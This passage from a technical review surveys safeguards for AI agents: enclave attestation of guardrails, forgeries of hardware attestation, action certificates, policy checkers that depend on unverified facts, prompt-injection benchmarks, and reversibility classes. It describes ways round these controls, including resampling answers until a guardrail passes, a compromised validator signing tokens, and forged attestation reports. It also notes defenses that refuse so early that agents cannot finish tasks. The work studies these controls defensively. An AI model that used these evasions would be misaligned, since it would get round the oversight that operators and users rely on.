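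The table gives average times for two guardrails, one that detects unsafe content and one that checks facts. The times for writing a response don't include the time the guardrail takes.

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 checks for unsafe content | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| The agent writes a response in that test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki checks facts | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
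| The agent writes a response in that test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the signed document takes another 0.1 seconds, and the user can verify it in 5 milliseconds. The enclave needs a larger server, which costs $0.192 an hour compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one. That is 18.5 times as much, but only about $138 a month.

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising such a proof as proof of safety, partly because guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 recognized only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Loki caught 81% of false answers but rejected 39% of true ones. A valid proof can therefore accompany an unsafe answer that the guardrail examined and passed.

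A dishonest developer can test answers against the guardrail until a misleading one passes, because the guardrail's code has to be public for users to compute its hash. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that shows a genuine proof alongside false advice. As they describe it, the signed document also doesn't record how many answers the developer discarded before showing one to the user.

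The secret agent is another risk because m doesn't cover it. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent might bypass the guardrail without changing m. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompts from the developer, with no executable code.

The proof also covers only what runs inside the enclave. In the tests, Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside service, OpenRouter. A user can verify that the wrapper contains the code for sending the text there, and a secure connection can establish where the reply came from, much as a proof of web origin does. But neither establishes that OpenRouter ran Llama Guard 3. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

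An enclave could likewise give the kettle shop's customers good evidence that the shop applies its published refund rules to everyone, but not that the warehouse scanned the right parcel.

### How attestation can fail

All of this assumes that nobody can produce a valid signature for software that didn't run. Researchers have shown that this assumption is false for several widely used processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker places a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots and extracts secrets from the protected area. Both attacks work because the processor encrypts the same data at the same address the same way every time. Fixing this requires changing the hardware.

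These two attacks require access to the machine, which is hard to get in a guarded data center, but others need only software. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, forged attestation reports on AMD servers by changing the firmware that starts the machine. AMD's design treats this firmware as untrusted, so the protection should have held. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret that AMD's first processors with this technology use to derive their signing keys. Anyone with that secret can forge a valid report for any firmware version. Customers use the version number to tell a repaired machine from a vulnerable one, so a forged report can make a vulnerable machine look updated.

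The risk therefore depends on who controls the server. In Jin and colleagues' setting, the user is mainly concerned about a dishonest developer. A developer who owns the server has the physical and firmware access these attacks require, while one who rents from a cloud provider normally doesn't. The attacks also target the processor makers' attestation, whereas Nitro Enclaves use attestation from AWS. Nitro Enclaves avoid these particular weaknesses, but the user has to trust AWS to run its system honestly and securely.

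Shen and Qin note that the standard security model usually excludes physical attacks. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that the model should include them. *TEE Anchor* would add an organization's endorsement to the hardware's signature. Users would then also rely on that organization to look after its machines, much as Anderson's panel relied on guards and locks in 1972.

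Developers can also misuse an enclave that works as designed. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, tells them to pay attention to random numbers, timekeeping and side channels, which leak secrets through timing or memory use, for example. Any checker that limits the age of an approval would need an accurate clock. A later part of the series, *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), warns that connecting an enclave to an outside key service creates new opportunities for attack, even if the same company runs both.

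### What an action certificate records

Attestation covers the software that ran, but an auditor usually wants to know about a particular action, such as who approved it and where the data went. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes a certificate for each important action that keeps the same form whichever company's software runs the agent. Despite the title, which echoes Necula's, the certificate doesn't contain a mathematical proof that the action was safe. "Proof" here means a record that somebody can later inspect and replay. For an action a, the certificate is

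C(a) = (E(a), Q_r(a), Q_h(a), P(a), I(a))

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| E, the action envelope | The action and its goal, the agent and its organization, the software that ran it, what it was authorized to do, its place in a workflow, how it was to be evaluated, who was responsible, and which outside accounts and destinations it involved |
| Q_r, runtime receipts | Decisions before the input, before and after the tool call, and before the output |
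| Q_h, approval receipts | Who approved or refused, when, and through which system |
| P, proof and replay state | A summary, the evidence, the outcome and the results of later checks |
| I, integrity references | Hashes, attestations and similar material |

The first three fields contain mostly recorded evidence. For example, the envelope might record that an agent published a report from a company account to a private page, because an adapter classified the account and the page that way. If the page was public, the certificate contains a false input fact.

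The checks mainly verify the record itself. An auditor can recompute a hash of the certificate's contents to detect later changes. The replay software can also recompute the risk rating and compare the policy with the stored copy. If the page was wrongly classified as private from the start, the hash still matches and the replay reproduces the same decision. Several of Wang's other checks establish only that an entry exists, such as a declared destination or a reported outcome. An attestation in the last field could add evidence about which software ran, but Wang leaves stronger verification by outsiders to future work.

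The certificate records how much control the system had. An approval marked "pre_execution_gate" means the system could hold the action until somebody decided. One marked "observe_only" means the evidence arrived after the action had run or the agent had abandoned it. Two more classes cover cases where another safety system enforced the decision, or where the agent's own software ran the action without a firm stop for review. An auditor who saw only the word "approved" couldn't tell these cases apart.

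Wang tested the design on 96 recorded actions, made by replaying 24 scenarios through four kinds of agent software. The design made the expected decision every time, while a set of fixed rules made it 58% of the time. Wang hasn't published the scenarios or the exact thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how closely the design was fitted to those scenarios.

The software could replay every action, but the certificates contained, on average, only 51.6% of the expected runtime receipts. Many receipts were never created because some of the agent software reported actions only after they had happened. A successful replay is therefore poor evidence that the system monitored the whole action.

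Wang also removed parts of the design to see what they contributed. Without the hashes and other integrity material, every decision stayed the same, but later changes became harder to detect. Without the facts about outside accounts and destinations, 12 of the 96 decisions were wrong. So the decisions depended on facts that the certificate records but doesn't verify.

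## How many published safeguards depend on unverified inputs

Two surveys from 2026 cover closely related questions, but neither counts how many published safeguards depend on unverified inputs. Wang, Li and Tian examined 59 papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. They were studying the role of people in agent security, so they didn't record whether anyone checks the facts that a safeguard relies on.

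### What the surveys counted

Wang, Li and Tian sorted security mechanisms into five categories. The last column of the table, which is not from their survey, lists an input that each kind of mechanism uses without verifying.

| Mechanism | Papers | Production systems | Taken as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on folders, addresses or tools | 4 | 16 | A path or address leads where it seems to |
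| Approval of individual actions | 5 | 15 | The person understood the request |
| Written policies | 13 | 14 | Whatever facts the rules mention |
| Trust labels on data or tools | 8 | 0 | The labels are right |
| Comparison with the user's intent | 5 | 0 | A model read the user's request correctly |

The eight papers on trust labels include those on CaMeL and Fides. Labels are only one kind of unverified input, so eight out of 59 is not the share of safeguards that depend on such inputs. Human approval is another kind, and 15 of the 21 production systems ask for it. The count of zero for production systems therefore doesn't mean that they avoid unverified inputs.

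The survey also covers many safeguards that have no checker. Five of the 14 production policy layers put the rules into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. Wang, Li and Tian also left out defenses that involve no people, so theirs isn't a sample of verified safeguards.

They also report that 15 of 41 defenses rely on a language model to judge whether an action fits the user's intent. The figure comes from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier survey they wrote with five other researchers. The survey covers 41 papers on defenses against prompt injection, collected up to October 20, 2025, and examines how each defense can explain its decisions in terms of what the user wanted. Fifteen defenses use a language model for this, and nine use people.

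The figure of 15 out of 41 (37%) could be too high or too low as an estimate for verified safeguards. Only 16 of the 41 defenses constrain what the agent does, while 18 filter or rewrite text and seven retrain the model or inspect its internal signals. The count of 15 also excludes any checker that gets a doubtful fact from a database, a label or a sensor instead of a model, which could make the estimate too low.

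### A count of 14 safeguards

A small count can show what the dependence looks like, though not how common it is. It covers 14 safeguards that their developers have described in papers. Each one decides or certifies something about an agent's actions by proof, exact rules, a calculated bound or signed evidence. Eleven of them are designs like LeanGuard and FORGE, whose inputs are databases, labels, classifiers, files or attestations. The other three extend the range:

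- Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, check the steps that an AI proposes for running batteries and power plants.
- Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, use logical rules to decide which outside tools an agent may install and when it may use them.
- Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, put a checker at the end of a chain of four agents.

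This is a convenience sample. CaMeL, Fides, Progent, VeriGuard and the Lean-Agent Protocol would also qualify. Zhang and colleagues describe VeriGuard as proving that generated policy code meets its specification, and the Lean-Agent Protocol uses Lean to check the actions of financial agents.

A safeguard counts as needing outside facts if some of its verdicts depend on unverified inputs other than statements about the tool call or the checker's own records. The developers have stated the dependence if they name it as an assumption, condition or limitation. A test has supplied false facts if the checker received a false statement through a channel it relies on. Planting instructions in a web page for the agent to read isn't enough, because that tests whether a misled agent can get past a checker that has the right facts.

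By these rules, 12 of the 14 safeguards need outside facts:

| Safeguard | What it proves or decides exactly | Source of input facts | Dependence stated? | False facts in tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Carrying Contracts, Ciliberto and colleagues | Each call keeps the contract's clauses true | Tool records, service replies, an appointed expert | Yes | No |
| LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues | Each call obeys the policy | Company database, confirmations | Yes | By accident |
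| FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues | No action runs if the rules derive a denial | Labels, event links, users' statements | Yes | No |
| ActGov, Zhang and colleagues | The rules never break the listed assertions | Records that a language model helps fill in | Yes | No |
| PACE, Li and colleagues | No recorded path from untrusted data to harm stays open | Origin labels, descriptions of tools | Yes | No |
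| Certified Speculative Execution, Zhou and colleagues | Each step stays within physical limits | Current state of the equipment | No | No |
| ToolGuardian, Ravindran and Deochake | Whether the rules admit a tool or a call | Tool descriptions, traces, trial runs, source code | Yes | Yes |
| File rules in Lean, Koomullil | A file is old, the user's own and in the sandbox | File dates and owners | Partly | No |
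| Probabilistic checker, Solko-Breslin and colleagues | An upper bound on the risk of a violation | Error rates of classifiers and tools | Yes | No |
| Certificate gate, Zhang, Zheng and Yang | An upper bound on wrong permissions | Page structure, text recognition | Yes | Yes |
| Label-tracking agent, Garby and colleagues | Labels follow every flow of data | Labels, files the user has authorized | Yes | Yes |
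| Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, Wang | The stored facts lead to the stored decision | Software that classifies accounts and destinations | Partly | No |

Papers on nine of the 12 safeguards clearly state that the safeguard depends on unverified inputs. Palumbo and colleagues, for example, write that the facts supplied to a policy "must faithfully describe" the relevant events. Papers on two more state it partly. Koomullil's caveat about recorded owners concerns the rule more than the record, and Wang leaves stronger outside verification to future work.

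Fewer papers test their safeguard's dependence on unverified inputs than disclose it. Researchers deliberately gave false facts to only three of the 12 safeguards. A fourth, LeanGuard, received some wrong confirmations by accident. For the other eight, the published tests assume correct inputs or don't address whether the inputs are correct. For instance, Solko-Breslin and colleagues used random numbers as error rates, and Ciliberto and colleagues have yet to test a running deployment.

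These totals can't be used as a rate for the field, because the sample favors papers that discuss where facts come from, and researchers who prove theorems have to list assumptions that other developers can leave out. Some entries are also debatable. Counting partial statements as statements would give 11 out of 12 instead of nine, and counting accidental errors as tests would give four instead of three. With either change, developers still state these assumptions much more often than they test what happens when the assumptions fail.

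### Guarantees that need no outside facts

The two remaining safeguards guarantee less about the world. Proof-of-Guardrail, by Jin and colleagues, certifies only that certain code ran, so the user has to trust the cloud provider but doesn't need any facts about the answer's subject. Safin and colleagues' checker compares an action and the resources it would touch with a fixed list of permitted combinations, and the call contains all the information the checker needs.

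Both teams tested forged evidence, such as altered documents and faked approvals. Forgeries are easy to test because the experimenter can change a document and see whether the software detects the change. Testing a false warehouse record is harder because the checker has nothing to compare it with. The experimenter would have to decide how often records are wrong and measure the resulting harm.

Several of the 12 safeguards in the table also have narrower guarantees about their own records, such as LeanGuard's guarantee that nobody can use the same confirmation twice and Ciliberto and colleagues' first theorem.

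*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for written conclusions. The system marks a claim as verified only if every observation in the proof comes from a recorded tool run. This stops a language model from inventing a measurement and then reasoning correctly from it. But if the tool returned a false measurement, the system can still mark the claim as verified.

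### Tools whose descriptions hide what they do

ToolGuardian's tests are an example of an experiment with false input facts. Ravindran and Deochake used eight malicious tools that others might offer to an agent, along with eight harmless ones. Each malicious tool was derived from a real open-source tool. It kept the original description and still did its advertised job, but it also did something harmful.

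ToolGuardian first reads a tool's description, then records its system calls, observes its effects in a trial run, and finally analyzes its source code. It turns the results into facts such as "this tool can run shell commands" and "this tool connects to the network", then applies exact rules to those facts to decide whether to admit the tool. If ToolGuardian had only the descriptions, it would have false or incomplete information about all eight malicious tools.

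With every kind of evidence except the source code, the rules judged 88% of the tools correctly and scored 0.86 on F1 for the tools they should refuse. If each verdict was simply "admit" or "refuse", those figures imply that two of the eight malicious tools got in and none of the harmless ones was refused:

accuracy = 14 / 16 = 0.875

F1 = (2 × 6) / (2 × 6 + 0 + 2) ≈ 0.86

Adding the source code exposed more risky behavior but also led ToolGuardian to block more harmless tools. Some useful tools can do dangerous things, but that doesn't show that they will.

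Ravindran and Deochake also compared three ways of deciding whether a tool call fits the task: logical rules, hand-written risk scores and a language model. With the fullest evidence, all three decided all 20 test scenarios correctly. Twenty scenarios are too few to show that the methods are equally good, but the result suggests that logical rules may be little more accurate than the other two methods when the evidence is good enough, although they remain easier to audit.

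### A controller that trusts its reading of the battery

Zhou and colleagues test the agent much harder but don't change the facts. They start from the problem that a solver can work out a safe and cheap way to run a battery but may be slow, while a language model drafts a plan quickly but the plan may break physical limits.

In their design, the model proposes several steps at once. A trusted verifier simulates them from the current state and cuts the plan off before the first forbidden step. The controller then takes the longest remaining run of steps that satisfies

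g + V(s′) ≤ V(s) + τ|V(s)|

Here g is the cost of those steps, V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated costs of finishing the day from the states before and after them, and τ sets how much extra cost is acceptable. If no steps qualify, the solver chooses the next action.

A language model with 12 billion parameters broke the battery's limits in 98% of runs on its own, but no forbidden step ran with the verifier in place. The researchers also built an attacker that knew exactly how the verifier worked and made a new plan at every step. It failed to get a forbidden step through, but the controller had to call the solver every time and lost its speed advantage. In a larger test of deciding which power plants to run, a model with 8 billion parameters made the system 2.96 times as fast for 2.1% extra cost.

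The proof that no forbidden step runs is short. The controller applies a proposed step only if the verifier accepts it, and otherwise it applies a step from the solver that the verifier has also accepted. Zhou and colleagues state three assumptions for their guarantees:

- The solver can always supply a safe action.
- The cost estimate V is wrong by at most a certain amount.
- The source of the proposals may be anything at all.

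None of these covers whether the state s is correct. Suppose a battery holds 2 kilowatt-hours, but a faulty sensor reports 4. The model proposes drawing 3 kilowatt-hours during the next hour. The verifier computes 4 − 3 = 1 and accepts the step because the battery would stay above zero. The real battery runs out after supplying 2 of the planned 3 kilowatt-hours.

The same design's treatment of cost shows that a developer can account for such errors explicitly. Zhou and colleagues measure how far their cost estimates deviate from the true costs on held-out data, and their bound on extra cost grows with that error. The safety guarantee has no similar term for errors in s. This omission is reasonable in a simulation, where the program has access to the battery's exact charge, but a real installation would need evidence of how accurate its sensors are.

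### A test whose policy contains the answers

Some tests are built so that their inputs are always correct. Safin and colleagues built a chain of four agents that handles tasks on a store of emails. A supervisor passes each task along, a researcher gathers information, a validator reviews the proposed action, and an executor carries it out. Safin and colleagues had labeled 36 of the 60 tasks safe and the other 24 unsafe.

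Before the executor acts, it makes two checks. It requires a signed, single-use token showing that the validator approved this task, and it asks a separate policy program whether the action is permitted. The main measure is the unsafe action rate:

unsafe actions that ran / 24

In the most severe attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a compromised version that approved every action and held the secret key for signing tokens. All the unsafe actions ran without the executor's checks, and none ran with both checks in place. The policy program alone blocked all of them. The token check alone blocked none, because the attacker could sign valid tokens, and a signature shows only where a token came from, not whether the action is permitted.

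But in most of the experiments, the policy program just looked up each task's label. It blocked the 24 tasks labeled unsafe, and the score counted how many of those same 24 tasks ran. The 0% rate therefore shows that the executor obeyed the policy program and that the attack couldn't get around it. Safin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that anyone could have written a correct policy without the labels.

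They therefore wrote a second policy by hand, which lists the permitted combinations of actions and resources and does not use the labels. Its decisions matched the labels on all 60 tasks, and the unsafe action rate stayed at 0%. This is better evidence, but the same group wrote the tasks, the labels and the policy. The tasks also involve only 13 types of action, so a short list can cover them. Even if the 24 unsafe tasks had been a random sample of future unsafe tasks, a policy with a perfect score on them could still wrongly permit up to about 12% of future ones, at the 95% confidence level.

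A small change would have made the experiment informative about wrong inputs. With the validator compromised and the key stolen, the policy program is the only remaining barrier, so

unsafe action rate = unsafe tasks the policy wrongly permits / 24

If three entries in the policy were wrong, the rate would be 3/24, or 12.5%, though an intact validator might catch some of those three. The published results can't show how much protection the review adds when the policy is imperfect. Repeating the experiment with deliberate errors in the policy and an intact validator would measure this.

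LeanGuard's evaluation is circular in a similar way. It counts forbidden calls using the policy that LeanGuard enforces, so the count had to fall to zero. Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge the conversations against the benchmark's written policy. It flagged 9.7% of them without LeanGuard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and its explanations. The judge made mistakes and was also one of the models under test, so the true improvement may be larger or smaller. Still, the gap between the two measures shows why an evaluation shouldn't rely only on a score based on the checker's own rules.

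### Benchmarks that let a safeguard ignore the world

The choice of tasks can also hide a safeguard's dependence on outside facts. The *Landscape* survey found that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's request specifies completely. An agent can finish such a task without relying on anything it reads along the way, so a defense that ignores or isolates outside information looks both safe and useful.

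In real tasks, an agent often can't know the right action until it looks something up. A user may ask it to follow a project's configuration file, or to take one action if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. An attacker who controls what the agent finds can change its decision without planting an obvious command.

The researchers tested eight defenses on AgentPI, a benchmark they built around five kinds of tasks like these, with matching attacks. None combined strong protection, high task completion and low delay. Some of the defenses that control actions used up to three times as much computing as an undefended agent, and others refused so early that the agent couldn't finish complex tasks.

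Many of the safeguards in the table were tested on benchmarks in which an attacker tries to add an unrelated action to a fully specified task. A checker can often block that action without verifying any outside fact. These benchmarks are useful for testing defenses against prompt injection, but a low attack success rate is little evidence of how a safeguard performs when a legitimate task depends on a false price or an outdated approval.

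### Where bugs turned up in verified distributed systems

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington asked a related question about verified software. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with proofs of correctness. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even if messages arrive late or get lost.

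Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reviewing and testing the code. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most came from wrong assumptions at the boundary between verified and unverified code. The team then built a tool to test these boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

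The study supports verification, since the verified parts held up well. Developers of agent safeguards can also use it to judge where faults are likely. The adapter that reads a shop's database does much the same job as the layer that reads messages from a network, and a wrong specification is a failure of adequacy.

Later tests of agent safeguards fit this pattern. Testing at the boundary exposed the price errors in LeanGuard's adapter and the early failures of Zhang, Zheng and Yang's verifiers, both of which were outside the exact decision rule.

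But the 2017 study probably understates the problem for agents. A distributed database is only supposed to return what a client stored, so nobody would report a bug if a client stored the wrong price and the database returned it. A safeguard that uses that price to approve a payment can still fail, because it is meant to stop incorrect payments.

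## Designs that remove, limit or disclose unverified inputs

A developer whose safeguard depends on an unverified input can rewrite the rule so that it no longer needs the input, limit the damage a false value can do, have the most important facts rechecked before the agent acts, or tell users which facts nobody has verified. Most of these options make the safeguard depend on something else instead, ideally a fact that is easier to check.

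### Rules that need fewer outside facts

Some rules depend only on records that the checker keeps itself. The kettle shop could add a rule limiting its agent's refunds to 400 euros a day. The checker enforces this by adding up the refunds it has allowed, so it needs no information from the warehouse. It still relies on every refund passing through it and on each recorded amount being correct.

On its own, this rule would let people who never returned anything collect up to 400 euros a day. Combined with the rule about returned goods, it limits the loss if a software fault marks every order as "returned". It also makes some honest customers wait for their refund after a busy morning.

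Another option is to have the service that owns the data test the condition as it makes the change, as Santos-Grueiro does for approvals. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this in the PostgreSQL database. In one test case, an agent has read that a saved copy of a dataset passed validation, and it asks to make that copy the live version. Meanwhile, another program changes the copy's record. If the validation result is now "failed", the agent's request is unsafe, but if only an audit field has changed, the request is still safe.

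| The guard blocks the write if | Blocked after a harmless change | Tasks that ended safely and correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| This record has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

The three guards each handled 3,520 scripted decisions without allowing an unsafe write. Software that checked the condition and then wrote as a separate step made unsafe writes in 45.5% of decisions when the researchers forced a change between the check and the write. Including the condition in the write itself took a median of 0.19 milliseconds.

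Zheng and colleagues also found an unverified input that is easy to remove. A guard that compares version numbers needs to know which version the agent read. When the agent supplied that number, the guard let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of decisions across three small models. In 43.7% of its proposals, the worst model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen. When the host software kept its own record of the version, the guard let no unsafe writes through.

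The guard that tests the safety condition protects only against hazards the condition covers. The researchers tried five further hazards outside their conditions, and the guard missed all five. A single database statement can test the row it is changing, but a condition that involves another table or an outside approval service needs more coordination.

*Global Coherence* (2026) describes a similar limit for version checks. These checks make agents behave as if they had taken turns, but only if the software recorded every item each agent relied on, which is hard to do with a language model.

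### Claims that the server checks

Agents often attach a reason to a tool call. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) instead have the agent fill in a form with the tool it is using, which records the call affects and how many, which policy allows the call, and which untrusted material the agent has read. The server then compares these claims with its own records and with the call.

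Suppose the shop's manager asks for an export of at most 50 orders. For numbers like this, the server requires

amount in the call ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount the user allowed

A call for 40 orders with a claim of "up to 50" passes. If planted text leads the agent to request 5,000 orders and claim 5,000, the server refuses because the claim exceeds what the manager allowed. The server refuses a call when it finds a clear contradiction, and sends it to a person for review when a fact is missing, uncertainty is high or the tool is risky. It applies the strictest verdict from this check and its other controls, so a persuasive claim can't gain the agent extra permission.

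The safeguard then no longer relies on the agent's account of its action. But the server's facts still have to be correct, including the limit of 50, which some other software must have derived from the manager's request. Zhu and Wang state that their check doesn't create such facts.

One evaluation used 96 test cases, each with a serious contradiction. A system that accepted any written justification allowed 62.5% of them. Requiring a correctly formatted form reduced this to 57.3%, comparing the form with the call reduced it to 36.5%, and comparing the form with all the server's facts reduced it to zero. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same rules defined both the program and the correct answers. In a test with 12 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, the simplest version held every attack for review because all of them used high-risk banking tools. The full check refused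 them instead.

The comparison takes less than a millisecond, but agents don't always fill in the form correctly. Two of four models each got the expected verdict in all 24 first attempts, while a third did so in only 7. Telling the models about their errors didn't help overall. After feedback, 3 of 96 attempts went from wrong to right and 8 went from right to wrong.

### Safety margins and expiry times

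If the checker has to use a doubtful number, it can leave a margin for error. Ciliberto and colleagues list several kinds of outside change that a contract can handle this way. For instance, if other people can withdraw money from the same account up to an agreed limit, the contract can leave that amount untouched. If a quantity changes at a limited rate, the margin has to cover how much it could change over the longest time until the action ends.

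Take the battery whose sensor may be wrong. Let x be the reading, e the largest possible error, r the fastest rate at which other devices can drain the battery, and t the time since the reading. The agent can safely draw up to

x − e − r × t

If a reading of 4 kilowatt-hours is 15 minutes old, its error is at most 0.3 kilowatt-hours and the drain is at most 1 kilowatt-hour per hour, the limit is 4 − 0.3 − 0.25 = 3.45 kilowatt-hours. The limit reaches zero when the reading is 3.7 hours old, so a margin that grows with time also works as an expiry time.

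The formula is reliable only if the sensor's error stays within the assumed bound. A sensor that reports 4 kilowatt-hours when the battery holds 2 has an error of 2, far more than the 0.3 the developer allowed for. A margin of 2 would cover that error, but then the agent could draw only 1.75 kilowatt-hours even when the sensor was right. If someone may be tampering with the sensor, there may be no useful bound, because an error rate measured in normal use doesn't limit what an attacker can do.

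Other facts have an expiry time. A hotel might hold a room until 6 p.m., so the agent has to complete the booking, renew the hold or release the room by then. An expiry time limits how long the agent can rely on an outdated fact, but it doesn't help if the fact was wrong from the start. Ciliberto and colleagues propose margins and expiry times as design options but haven't measured how well they work in practice.

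### Actions that someone can undo

A false fact does less harm if somebody can reverse what the agent did. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing outside | 333 |
| R1 | Somebody can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 |
| R2 | A further action can compensate at a known, limited cost | 18 |
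| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4 | Nobody can undo it, as with a message that outsiders have read | 115 |

Their software asks for approval by default before any action in the last three classes. An action qualifies as R1 only if somebody has saved the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the agent already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

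These conditions are also input facts, and the class labels may be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with the help of AI. When Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, he agreed with the draft label for 75 and chose a less reversible class for 67. This suggests that people can easily disagree about what counts as reversible, although the review wasn't independent.

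The experiments also showed that an undo can cause damage. In eight tests, an agent edited a file, a colleague edited it afterwards, and the software then restored the saved copy. Each time, this removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. A method that merged the two versions kept the colleague's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when the edits were on the same line. Deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added.

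The classes also did not save people much work. In 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times under a simple rule that asks before every write.

Few agent systems offer an undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a way to roll back in 27 of 435 works, and fewer still could undo an outside effect such as a payment. *POLAR* describes two systems with recovery plans. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order after a failure, and STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate undo agent. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, note that researchers have often tested recovery only in environments they can reset, which is not possible with a customer's bank account.

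### Time to object

An action is harder to undo after money has been paid out, so some systems wait before acting on a fact. Polymarket's oracle, UMA, leaves each proposed answer open to challenge for two hours to two days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). If an answer is challenged, the vote takes another 48 to 96 hours.

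People dispute about 1.5% of proposed answers, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts markets instead of proposals and reports 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those settled through UMA.

A low dispute rate could mean that few answers are wrong or that few people are checking. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong and d the share of those that somebody challenges. If nobody challenges a correct answer, then

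disputed = w × d
wrong and unchallenged = w × (1 − d)

A dispute rate of 1.5% could mean that 1.5% of answers are wrong and people catch all of them. It could also mean that 6% are wrong and people catch a quarter of those, so 4.5% of all answers are wrong and become final.

A waiting period therefore helps only if someone has better information and a reason to use it. Traders in a prediction market have a reason because their money is at stake. If the kettle shop held each refund for two days, it would catch a wrongly scanned parcel only if someone in the warehouse counted the kettles in that time, and every honest customer would wait two days longer. The rules must also allow people to object that the published data is wrong. After the temperature spikes in Paris, an objection that the thermometer was wrong would have been useless if the contract accepted whatever the named source had published.

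The system also relies on whoever decides disputes. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that large holders of UMA's tokens can influence the results. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) describes a newer version of the oracle that can restrict who proposes answers. This may keep out careless proposals, but it does not change who votes on disputes.

### Several feeds and one median

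If several sources report the same quantity, the checker can use the median, which is the middle value once the readings are in order. Suppose there are 2f + 1 feeds and at most f of them are corrupt, meaning that they may report anything. The median then has f readings below it and f above it, counting ties on either side. Together with the median itself, the lower group has f + 1 readings. At most f of these are corrupt, so at least one is honest, and the median is at least as high as that reading. The same argument for the upper group shows that some honest reading is at least as high as the median:

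lowest honest reading ≤ median ≤ highest honest reading

*AutoPilot* (2026) gives a short proof that also covers more than 2f + 1 reports.

If five temperature feeds report 15.9, 16.1, 16.4, 22 and 22 degrees, and the last two are corrupt, then f is 2 and the median is 16.4, an honest reading. The average is 18.48, higher than any honest reading. If the two corrupt feeds reported 1,000 degrees instead, the average would jump to about 410, but the median would still be 16.4. A third corrupt feed would break the guarantee, because the median of 15.9, 16.1, 22, 22 and 22 is 22.

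Suppose the five feeds are websites that all republish readings from the same thermometer. Somebody heats it, and the websites report 22, 22, 21.9, 22 and 22 degrees while the air around the station is at 16. Every website has copied its source honestly, so the median is within the honest range, as the proof guarantees, but that range is now 21.9 to 22. The median protects against a bad sensor only if no single sensor feeds more than f of the websites. The same limit applies to anything else they share, such as a weather agency or a software supplier. A developer who doesn't trace where the websites get their data may count one source as five.

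Truly independent feeds cost more, and they may disagree for good reasons. Five accurate thermometers in different places could give readings anywhere from 14 to 18 degrees. Two corrupt feeds could then push the median toward either end of that range, which matters if a payment depends on whether the temperature reached 17.

When the feeds belong to a network of computers that must agree on one value, the network often needs 3f + 1 members, because it waits for 2f + 1 values and up to f members may never answer. *DORA* (Chakka, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reduces this to 2f + 1 members by using a blockchain to order messages and by accepting the first group of f + 1 values that lie close together. Such a group includes at least one value from an honest member, so even its average can't be far from that value. In the temperature example, the network could accept 15.9, 16.1 and 16.4, but the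 two readings of 22 are too few to form a group.

Chakka and colleagues tested the idea on 30 days of bitcoin prices from seven exchanges, including the days when the exchange FTX collapsed. The average price was about 19,600 dollars. A group formed in 99% of rounds when the allowed distance was 53 dollars, and in 93% when it was 25 dollars. When no group forms, the system uses the median of 2f + 1 values instead. They also point out that most data sources don't sign their data, so a corrupt member of the network can invent a reading and attribute it to an honest source.

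### Choosing which facts to recheck

An agent that rechecked every fact before every action would be slow and expensive. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that whether to recheck a fact should depend on the action as well as the fact. In their example, a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago may be good enough for sending printed documents but not for sending something valuable.

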